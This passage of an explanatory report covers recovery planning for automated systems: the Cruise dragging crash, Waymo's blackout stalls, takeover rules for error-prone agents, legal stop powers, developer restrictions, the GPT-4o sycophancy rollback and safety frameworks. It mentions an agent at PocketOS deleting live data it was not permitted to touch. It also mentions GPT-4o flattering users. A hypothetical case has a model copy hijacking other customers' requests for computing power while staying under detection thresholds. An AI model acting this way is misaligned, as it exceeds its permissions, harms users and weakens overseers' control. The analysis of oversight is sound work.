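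The car moved because its software had misclassified the collision. The software estimated where the impact was from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The pedestrian was on the ground, and the relevant sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the impact as a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software kept searching for somewhere to stop.

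Cruise had designed the pull-over to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Despite its name, a minimal risk condition needn't be the least risky option. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car should at least know where any nearby people are, including under the car, before it moves. A car is less likely to obstruct traffic at the roadside than in a lane, but moving it there is dangerous if somebody is underneath. At 1.78 seconds the robotaxi was stationary. Staying there wouldn't have added much to the harm, but the software kept the car there for only 0.05 seconds.

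In a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen this response because of public complaints about robotaxis blocking the road. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives this some support, since it describes the manoeuvre as a way to minimise "safety risks and other disruption", but the published analysis doesn't settle the question.

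Koopman proposes that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should wait for remote staff to confirm that it can move. The robotaxi had sent them a request but didn't wait for the answer. To test the proposal, suppose that a car standing in a city lane has a one in 10,000 chance each minute of causing a serious injury, which is probably an overestimate, and that staff need two minutes. Waiting carries a risk of one in 5,000. If moving would injure a trapped person just as seriously, the car should move at once only when the chance that somebody is trapped is below one in 5,000. Cruise's software treated any unidentified object it hit as a possible pedestrian, so there was no basis for putting the chance that low.

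The calculation changes on a motorway. If standing still carried a risk of one in 100 each minute and staff took ten minutes to respond, the risk of waiting would be roughly one in ten. Moving could then be right after a light contact with an unidentified object, though still not after hitting a person. The wait may also be much longer than planned if many cars request help at once, as happened when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's robotaxis waiting for remote staff. Koopman's proposal is therefore strongest for city streets, with staff who can respond within a minute or two.

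Remote staff could also have given the wrong answer. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and another saw the car already pulling over, though the law firm that investigated for Cruise couldn't question either of them. The remote team still described the crash as a minor collision, and Cruise took two hours to raise it to the highest level of severity. A confirmation rule should therefore require a specific question, such as whether anybody is under the car or touching it, and keep the car still until somebody answers no.

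Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving software and updated it so that a car in the same situation would stay still. Cruise treats the misread collision as the main cause and the map error as a contributing factor. The update addresses the misreading that Cruise found, but waiting for confirmation would also guard against misreadings that nobody has found yet.

The recall report also estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That figure can help to decide whether the fleet should stay on the road, but it is little help in deciding what a car should do after it has hit somebody, because by then the rare event has happened. For that decision, Cruise needed an estimate of the chance that somebody was trapped, given a collision with a possible pedestrian.

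California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. The state's motor-vehicle department accused the company of failing to tell it about the dragging. Cruise had relied on a video to show the dragging, but connection problems may have kept officials from seeing it properly.

### When errors come in clusters

So far the decision rule has treated each error separately, but one error can lead to others. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, then misread the result of that edit as well. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

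error rate now = base rate + the fading effects of past errors

The researchers first tested whether an agent's past errors help to predict its next ones. One dataset, AgentLogs, had 163 coding sessions from five software projects. The test used 78 held-out sessions, which contained 52 errors in total. The other dataset, ODCV-Bench, had 950 runs in which agents faced conflicting goals and constraints, with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions.

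In both datasets, a model that included past errors predicted better than the same model without them. For the timing of errors in the coding sessions, the gain was 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which means the model with past errors gave each of the 52 errors a roughly 21% higher likelihood on average. For ODCV-Bench, the gain was 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions (interval 1.9 to 7.0). These improvements are modest, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The error labels in the coding sessions are provisional, and the intervals don't account for mistakes in those labels.

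The retailer could use this idea to decide when its clerks should take over from the agent. Suppose the agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour, and each error raises that rate by 0.5, an increase that halves every hour. An error costs $100. Putting the clerks in charge prevents the errors but costs an extra $50 an hour, so they should take over whenever the rate is above 0.5. After a single error the rate is 0.6, and it falls to 0.5 in about 19 minutes. If a second error comes an hour after the first, the rate jumps to 0.85 and the clerks should stay in charge for about 54 minutes.

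Yan and colleagues tested their takeover policy only in a simulation, where they had specified how errors spread and how much checking helps. The policy scored better than keeping either the agent or a human in charge throughout, but its behaviour depended heavily on the assumptions. In runs that began with the agent in charge, humans had control 0.9% of the time when past errors had half their standard effect, 46.4% at the standard setting and 73.6% at one and a half times the standard. Raising the cost of human work from 25% below the standard to 25% above it cut the human share from 76.0% to 13.7%. The retailer would have to measure these quantities for its own agent before using such a policy, because it can't infer them from 52 errors in other people's coding sessions.

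The history should also include whether the agent resolved its earlier errors. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents that had recovered from one error resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. The agents may have learned what worked, or some types of error may be easier to fix. Either way, although a recent error can make another more likely, an agent that recovered from it is less likely to need help with a repeat.

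The takeover model assumes that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. If the retailer learns of a stray refund from a complaint two days later, the rise in error rate in the example has already passed, and putting the clerks in charge gains nothing. The model also has no emergency stop. The supervisor can make a handover more or less likely in the next few minutes, but can't order one for a particular moment. The model might help the retailer decide how closely to watch the agent after a morning of errors, but the payment program still needs its own rule for blocking a payment in time.

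## Assigning authority and checking that help will arrive

The payment program can block payments within a minute only if the retailer has given it permission, and the block is useful only if somebody then comes to review it. A recovery plan therefore has to list everyone who might act when the system goes wrong, with the information they have, what they are technically able to do and what they are allowed to do. Here is the retailer's list, with a row for emergency services that a robotaxi company would need:

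| Participant | Information | Able to | Allowed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic safeguard (the payment program) | The bank's name for the account holder and the name on the order | Hold or block payments at once | Block payments after two mismatches |
| Operator (the night supervisor) | Alarms, the log, single orders | Block payments, cut off the agent, call in the clerks | Do all of these without asking |
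| Deployer's manager (the head of payments) | Reports from the supervisor and engineers | Give instructions to staff | Approve a database restore or a restart |
| Developer of the model | The model's behaviour across many customers, but not the retailer's orders | Repair, restrict or withdraw the model | Whatever its contracts permit |
| Infrastructure provider (the bank, the hosting company) | Payments and stored data, but not the reasons for them | Stop payments, restore backups, close accounts | Whatever its contracts and the law permit |
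| Emergency services | The car and the street around it | Push or drive a car out of the way, call the company | In California, direct a fleet to leave an area |
| Regulator | Company reports, complaints, crash records | Restrict or suspend a permit | Act on the grounds the law gives |

Recovery fails when a party's ability to act doesn't match its authority or its information. The agent at PocketOS was able to delete live data that nobody had allowed it to touch. The supervisor who saw three odd payments on a Friday evening was able to stop the agent but didn't know whether she was allowed to. A developer can withdraw a faulty model from every customer, but it has no record of who owns which bank account, so it depends on the retailer to report the problem.

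Regulators often have wide powers but little information. In January 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission asked the robotaxi company Waymo how many of its cars had stalled during a San Francisco power cut the month before. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative declined to answer, citing trade secrets. The company gave the commission a figure three weeks later.

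The retailer can look for gaps by checking one recovery action at a time. For an engineer to restore the database at 2 a.m., the supervisor has to notice the problem and the head of payments has to approve the restoration. If the plan has a night-time phone number for only two of these three people, nobody can restore the database before morning.

### Which actions need approval

A planner can pre-authorise an action, require someone's approval for it, or forbid it. Pre-authorisation suits actions that are easy to reverse, or where waiting for approval would do more harm than a mistake. Requiring approval makes sense when a mistake would be serious and the system can wait safely for the answer. The plan should forbid any action that would destroy the means of recovery.

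| Action | Class | Who acts | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a refund or block all payments | Pre-authorised | Payment program or supervisor | Nobody |
| Cut off the agent and call in the clerks | Pre-authorised | Supervisor | Nobody |
| Resume after a false alarm | Pre-authorised | Supervisor, once the customers confirm that the accounts are right | Nobody |
| Resume after a real error | Approval needed | Engineer | Head of payments |
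| Restore the database | Approval needed | Engineer | Head of payments |
| Delete logs or backups during an incident | Forbidden | | |
| Lift a block on the agent from the agent's own account | Forbidden | | |

The agent's ordinary work needs limits too. The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, guidance for AI in healthcare, distinguishes soft limits, which a system may cross but which warn staff when crossed that they may soon have to take over, from hard limits, which it must never cross. The refund agent pays out about $72,000 on a normal day, so the retailer might set a soft limit of $80,000 a day and, as a hard limit, cap each refund at the original payment.

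Pausing and resuming an agent often require different approvers because the two decisions require different evidence. To pause the agent, the supervisor only has to know that something may be wrong. To restart it after a real error, somebody has to know that the cause is gone, which usually takes an engineer. The supervisor is also under pressure to restart early, since the queue grows by forty customers an hour and she hears their complaints. The head of payments is under less of this pressure and can insist on the test refunds.

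But she should not have to approve every restart. Only about one block in 91 follows a real error, so she would soon approve restarts without looking. If she were asleep, a false alarm at 8 p.m. could hold up 720 refund requests by 8 a.m. The supervisor should therefore be able to end a false alarm without her approval, after checking who owns the accounts.

Waymo's freeway driving shows what can happen when a company decides both when to pause its system and when to resume. Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026) reports that the company took its cars off freeways after 13 incidents in construction zones in April and May, planning to keep them off until a software update. By November the cars were back on California's freeways, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered them off. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways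 due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". Waymo can't lift this second pause by itself, whether the update failed or the cars met a new problem.

Restarting a suspended service may require approval from two regulators. In California, a robotaxi company needs a permit from the DMV to drive and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The commission has asked whether its staff should be able to restore a suspended passenger permit once the DMV has restored the driving permit and the company has shown how it solved the problem. In its reply, Waymo (2026) argued that staff should decide unless the circumstances are unusual. A staff decision would be quicker than a vote of the commissioners, but it would rely more on the DMV's judgement.

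### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

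The company's filing to the commission gives the order of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Signals start to go dark, and the cars cross without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to its depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the return of the cars |
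| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, so some stopped more than once, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others by hand, at least 63 times by SFCTA's count.

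At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

The city had trouble reaching anyone at Waymo who could move the cars. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports from a city hearing in March 2026 that the emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor tried his contacts among Waymo's executives and got through almost at once, so the company had people available, but the dispatchers had no way to reach them. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

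City officials could see the blocked streets but could not regulate Waymo, because that authority belongs to the state. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls local officials "some of the best informed and yet least empowered actors" in automated driving. Waymo could suspend its service, but it may have lacked the information. The company said its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., whereas the head of the city's emergency department recalled problems almost as soon as the power went out.

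Even after requests surged, Waymo took nearly an hour to suspend rides. Its incident manager told the hearing that the company didn't cancel trips immediately because it tries to get passengers to their destinations. Waymo had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when the power would return, which were too optimistic. Koopman, quoted by Fortune, called the episode an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Trying to get passengers to their destinations is a good reason to let them finish their trips, but it doesn't explain why Waymo kept accepting new ones. A plan could have authorised staff in advance to refuse new rides in the area and left a manager to decide what to do about trips in progress.

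"Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," the incident manager said, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Its staff can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The company told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and now sorts problems by urgency. It declined to disclose how many cars it has for each remote operator or when it would add capacity, so outsiders can't judge whether it could handle another surge.

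### Why the rule failed at scale

Asking a person before crossing is a sensible rule for a single car. It fails when one cause makes hundreds of cars ask at the same time. Suppose a robotaxi company normally gets 100 requests an hour and its staff can answer 240, or four a minute. A small outage that doubles the requests to 200 causes hardly any delay. Then a large outage raises them to 1,000 an hour:

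| Minutes since the outage began | Requests received | Answered | Waiting | Wait for the last in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 4 | 13 | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 83 | 20 | 63 | 16 minutes |
| 30 | 500 | 120 | 380 | 95 minutes |
| 60 | 1,000 | 240 | 760 | 190 minutes |

Within a minute of the outage starting, cars that ask for help face a wait of more than two minutes. If the power returns after half an hour and requests fall back to 100 an hour, the queue shrinks by only 140 an hour, so the staff need another two hours and 43 minutes to clear it.

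Doubling the staff would cut the queue after half an hour to 260 requests and the longest wait to about 33 minutes, still far too long for a car in an intersection. To keep up, the company would need more than four times its normal staff, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If marking the blacked-out area removes four in five requests, 200 an hour remain, which the usual staff can handle.

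Real queues can be worse than this one, because a car that stops to ask for help may block others, which then need it too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from the blackout. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may spend their time on cars that can't move until somebody frees the one in front.

Sorting requests by urgency helps, although it doesn't shorten the queue. Suppose one request in ten comes from a car that is blocking a junction or an emergency route. That makes 100 urgent requests an hour, which staff can answer almost at once, spending the rest of their time on the others. After half an hour, 380 cars are still waiting, and the last of them will wait 163 minutes instead of 95, but none of them is blocking a junction or an emergency route.

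### A default for unanswered requests

During the large outage, the staff can answer only 240 of every 1,000 requests as they come in. The other 760 join a growing queue, and for those cars, their behavior without an answer matters most. Waymo's cars waited for an answer. Every rule that requires approval therefore needs a time limit and a default action that the system takes if nobody has answered by then.

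The University of York guidance asks planners to decide whether a medical AI system should keep working during a handover, hold its output steady or return to its last safe output, and for how long. If the system controls an insulin infusion, a steady dose may be safe for a few minutes but not overnight. The right default depends on the harm that waiting does:

| Question for a person | Time limit | Default if nobody answers |
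|---|---|---|
| May the robotaxi cross at this dark signal? | 30 seconds | Cross as at a four-way stop if the way is clear; otherwise park out of traffic |
| May the robotaxi move after hitting a possible pedestrian? | None | Stay still and call emergency services |
| May the agent pay this mismatched refund? | One day | Keep the money on hold and pass the case to a clerk |
| May the agent cancel this order before the 4 p.m. delivery? | 3:45 p.m. | Keep the parcel off the van |

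Waiting would have been safer in the Cruise crash, but it caused the trouble in San Francisco, so a company can't use one default for every question its cars send.

For an irreversible action, silence should never count as approval. Otherwise, an agent that sends more requests than its supervisor can read will get approval for the unread ones. The retailer can treat silence as approval for a spelling correction in the clerks' instructions, but not for a payment.

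Help may also depend on whatever has failed. Smith points out that if the power cut had taken down the wireless networks, no remote assistant could have reached the cars, and the default would have applied in every case. The retailer has a similar weakness if its hosting company runs both the agent and the program that sends alarms to the supervisor. A text message sent through a separate company would still reach her.

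### Recovery when experts are scarce

A remote assistant can confirm a crossing in seconds, but an engineer may need an hour to find the cause of a software fault. In *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*, Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026) studied how to share a few experts among many AI workflows. In their model, an agent works through several stages while the platform saves checkpoints. An automated test then detects an error but can't reliably show where it began. The system can try a repair immediately or wait for an expert's diagnosis.

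Under the model, the system can choose only among repairs that the organisation has approved in advance until the problem is diagnosed. The expert's report can then change the list of approved repairs. For example, the retailer could let its agent rerun a failed report without asking, but allow a database restore only after an engineer has found wrong account numbers.

Diagnosis also helps the system choose a checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues give an example with three stages, in which a test fails and an expert then reports that the error probably began in stage 2:

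| Where the earliest error is | Probability after the failed test | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 16.2% | 5.1% |
| Stage 2 | 33.8% | 73.7% |
| Stage 3 | 43.2% | 20.2% |
| Nowhere (the work is valid) | 6.8% | 1.1% |

Restarting from the checkpoint after stage 2 saves the most work but keeps any error from the first two stages. The chance of keeping an error is 50% before the report and 79% after it. Restarting from the checkpoint after stage 1 lowers that chance to 16% before the report and 5% after it, but requires repeating stage 2.

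The number of experts affects this choice too. If an expert will be free later, the system can risk restarting from a late checkpoint, because the expert can find the error if the repair fails. If no expert will be free, it may be better to restart from an earlier checkpoint, even though that discards more work. Zhou and colleagues prove that adding experts never moves the best first restart point earlier, provided that rebuilding everything is the best response to a failed repair when no expert is available. In one of their examples, a second expert moves the best restart point from after stage 1 to after stage 3.

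Hiring more experts can reduce or increase the work they do. In another example, a single expert serving two workflows diagnoses both before any repair. With two experts, the first workflow can safely try a repair before asking, and the expected number of diagnoses falls from 2 to 1.5. In larger simulations, the share of workflows that asked for a diagnosis before their first repair instead rose from 44% with one expert to 89% with three. About 88% of workflows finished on time in either case, and the benefit of having more experts came mainly from cheaper repairs. A company that bases its staffing on last year's requests could therefore hire too many experts or too few.

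Asking experts about every failure did much worse than never asking. In simulations where one diagnosis per workflow would have taken 125% of the experts' time, this policy finished only 37% of workflows on time, compared with 88% for fully automated recovery. The researchers' own method, which asks only when the answer seems worth the wait, finished 89% and had lower repair costs. But it depends on knowing how accurate the experts are. When their reports were right 55% of the time but the method was set for 78% accuracy, it did worse than automated recovery.

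Zhou and colleagues then combined a simulated queue for experts with the results of real attempts to repair 177 software defects. Five AI models had tried to fix each defect, both with and without a diagnostic report. Compared with automated recovery, a simpler version of the method raised the share of tasks finished on time by 3.27 percentage points and the net value by 1.85%. The gain in value, 0.011 per task where a completed task is worth 1, is uncertain because its 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.057 to a gain of 0.035.

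The defects came from only 11 software projects, which helps to explain the wide interval. The reports may also have been better than an engineer's, because a model wrote them with the help of a known correct repair. Each defect had a single checkpoint, so the test couldn't show whether the method chooses checkpoints well. The evidence for requesting diagnoses selectively is stronger. Compared with requesting one for every failure, the method produced 5.8% more net value with 41% less diagnostic work.

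### Legal powers to stop or direct a system

During the blackout, California had already passed a law, AB 1777, that would give emergency officials some of the power they lacked. Its emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* confirms. They apply to companies whose cars drive without a person inside to operate them. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024) includes these requirements:

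- The company must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, through a person who has an overview of all its cars on public roads.
- That person must be able to immobilise a car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it.
- An official may send an emergency geofencing message, which tells the company to keep its cars out of an area for a stated time. The company must pass the direction to its fleet within two minutes.
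- If a car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it.

The geofencing provision has all the parts of a recovery rule. An emergency is the trigger, leaving or avoiding the area is the action, and the company has two minutes to act. The official sets how long the cars must stay away and can extend that time.

It wouldn't have solved every problem in San Francisco. The company has two minutes to send the direction, but a car stuck behind other cars can't obey it. Answering the phone quickly also helps little if the person who answers has to wait for an overloaded remote assistant. A company can check this in advance by counting how many cars its staff could move in ten minutes if officials asked for all of them at once.

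The state can also act against the company. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a power to limit a fleet's size, or where, how fast or in what weather it drives. The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars don't comply with a geofencing message. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports another rule, which penalizes companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Under that rule, a delay like the ambulance's 40 minutes could lead to a fine. These penalties give companies a reason to hire enough staff, but they don't clear a blocked road during an emergency.

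The European Union's AI Act assigns powers inside companies instead. The Act is in force, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Article 14 will require the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can override its outputs and stop it safely. Article 26 will require the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the deployer will have to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The article sets no limit in minutes or hours and no condition for resuming use.

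*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. For systems that the Act lists by their use, such as AI for hiring or credit assessment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of the original date of 2 August 2026 reported by the National Law Review. For AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The duties generally won't cover a system already on the market when they take effect unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

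A refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the retailer's own plan has to give the supervisor the authority to stop it. If the retailer also uses AI to screen job applicants, the Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply to that system.

The same regulation lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order the companies it supervises to correct a breach. The office must first send the company its preliminary findings and then give it a reasonable period to comply. It can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. These powers could force a company to repair a fault it has refused to fix for months, but the agent's supervisor can't count on them when the agent starts paying strangers at night.

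## Planning for a model that many customers depend on

The retailer's supervisor has one agent to stop and a team of clerks to replace it. The developer of the agent's model has a harder decision, because the same model runs inside thousands of other products and a change to it can affect them all at once. The developer also knows little about each product and can't tell, for example, whether a clerk checks the retailer's refunds afterwards.

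Suppose the developer has 5,000 business customers, and an update makes the model choose the wrong account for one refund in ten. Two hundred customers let the model make payments. Of these, 40 use it for refunds, as the retailer does, and each sends $300 an hour to strangers. A customer that loses access to the model pays an extra $50 an hour, on average, for people to do the work.

| Developer's action | Customers affected | Cost an hour | Loss prevented an hour |
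|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down | 5,000 | $250,000 | $12,000 |
| Block all payments by the model | 200 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Block refunds only | 40 | $2,000 | $12,000 |

The shutdown costs about twenty times as much as it saves. Blocking payments is worthwhile, but the developer has to know which customers use the model for payments. It can ask customers when they sign up, which is much easier than working it out during an incident.

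The developer can detect some faults that each customer would overlook. Suppose a milder fault leads each of the 40 retailers to report two odd payments in a week instead of the usual one. No retailer would think much of it, but the developer would have 80 reports where it expected 40, a rise of more than six standard deviations if the reports are independent. This works only if retailers report their odd payments, so the developer has to give them an easy way to do so.

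### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed that AI developers prepare a set of restrictions before release and decide who may apply them. They were mainly worried about catastrophes, such as a model that helps somebody design a pathogen, but the same restrictions suit smaller faults. They don't say for each kind whether a program should apply it, so the last column here follows from their examples:

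| Restriction | What it stops | Whom it harms | Can a program apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users: block some accounts, or admit only approved ones | Misuse by people the developer can identify | Honest customers who aren't on the approved list | Yes, if it can recognise the misuse |
| Rate of use: cap prompts, outputs or the number of users | Harm that depends on volume, such as mass disinformation | Heavy users, including agents that call the model often | Yes |
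| Capabilities: filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, stop customers from retraining it | Particular dangerous outputs | Customers who need the lost function | Filters, yes; retraining the model takes people and time |
| Uses: ban high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing | Harm in particular settings | Customers in those settings | Tools, yes; a ban requires knowing what customers do |
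| Shutdown: withdraw the model or switch it off | Further harm through the developer's own service | Everyone who depends on it | A temporary one, if harm would spread too fast for people |

A developer can combine these, for example by capping use for everyone except emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic action where people would be too slow. For instance, a filter has to catch a pathogen design before the user receives it, because nobody can take it back afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues also want people to be able to act when no threshold has been met, since the developer won't have foreseen every fault.

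A hypothetical case shows how little of a failure a developer may see. At 1 a.m., one copy of a model starts replacing other customers' requests with its own to get more computing power for a task. About 15% of requests get irrelevant answers, and the share rises to 30% over the next hour. People see only a tenth of the bad answers, because the rest go straight to other software. A program suspends the service when users mark 3% of all answers as unsatisfactory. Even if people mark every bad answer they see, they mark only 1.5% of all answers at first, and don't reach 3% until the end of that hour, when 30% of answers are bad.

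In the same case, essential customers on an approved list keep their access during the suspension, but about 15% of their requests still get irrelevant answers. By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out what is happening. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down on their own authority.

Developers already used some of these restrictions in 2023. OpenAI, for instance, blocked ChatGPT in Italy and withdrew an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text. Since then, several developers have included such restrictions in their published safety policies. Progress has been slower on the industry-wide procedure that O'Brien and colleagues also recommended. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked possible projects in AI security. They ranked shared incident-response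 playbooks third for cost-effectiveness and treated them as something the field still has to develop.

### How OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and most changes to OpenAI's default model reached them within a day or two. OpenAI began releasing an update to that model, GPT-4o, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

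OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause this, though each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test for it. Nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. Those reactions were weak evidence because people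 often like flattery, and user ratings won't reveal a fault that makes users give higher ratings.

OpenAI watched the first reactions for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm but left the faulty model in place. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

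The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI took more than half of that time to discover the problem. A faster rollback would have saved a day at most. OpenAI already had a good fallback and a quick interim action, but no trigger for using them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), pointed out that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a whole section against sycophancy. However, OpenAI had no release test for it.

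OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, mostly blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but compared the longer second account to a good postmortem of a service outage. In the second account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even without firm numbers. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

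These promises would help more with preventing errors than with recovering from them. Neither account gives a threshold at which OpenAI would withdraw a future update, or a deadline for deciding. Rolling back was also easier for OpenAI than it would be for many developers, because it runs ChatGPT itself and had replaced the old version only days before. If a business has rewritten its own software to suit a new model, a rollback may break that software.

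### What developers commit to in writing

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the most severe risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The two criteria that matter most here are whether the company has defined escalation procedures for incidents and whether it has defined how it will decide whether to develop and release a model.

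| Company | Escalation in an incident | Decision to develop or release |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 75% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% |
| G42 | 50% | 75% |
| xAI | 50% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 75% |
| Amazon | 25% | 75% |
| Magic | 25% | 50% |
| Meta | 10% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 75% |
| Naver | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% |

The median score is 25% for escalation and 62.5% for release decisions, so most companies do a better job of explaining how they will launch a model than how they will respond when it goes wrong. Nvidia scored highest on escalation because it commits to regular safety drills. The scores measure published text, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's internal practice may be better or worse, so Microsoft's engineers may have a plan despite its score of zero.

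In the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in how clearly they say who decides. Anthropic gives the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership decides, but the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils, but version 3.0 of its framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

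Their commitments to act are looser. Anthropic committed to developing procedures for pausing training, restricting access and responding to security incidents, and mentioned withdrawing a released model as a last resort. OpenAI committed to halting further development if a model reached its "critical" capability level, but didn't say what would happen to a model already in use. None of the incident commitments that Stelling and colleagues quote from these three companies has a time limit in hours or days.

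The main triggers in these frameworks are also poorly suited to everyday failures, because they mostly concern what a model is able to do, such as helping with a biological weapon. A model that flatters its users or pays strangers wouldn't set off any of them. Even the capability triggers can be hard to apply, as METR found with Anthropic's early warning threshold. A deployer should therefore read a framework to find out who makes decisions at the developer, and get any promise about response times in its own contract.

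Some commitments have become weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places, and went from promising to notify law enforcement immediately to saying that it may do so. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes elsewhere. They still credit Anthropic with a commitment to pause training, so their scores appear to reflect the earlier version.

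California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company is less likely to violate "we may restrict access" than "we will restrict access within an hour", so the law could give companies a reason to keep their wording vague unless regulators also require specific terms.

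### What organisations report doing after incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examined press reports of what companies, courts and regulators did after AI incidents. It used one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and a monitor run by the OECD. A language model listed the responses in each article, then gave the entry up to five labels from a list of 32. The model found responses in 6,902 entries, but a formatting problem removed nine, leaving 6,893.

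| Reported response | Share of classified entries, by collection |
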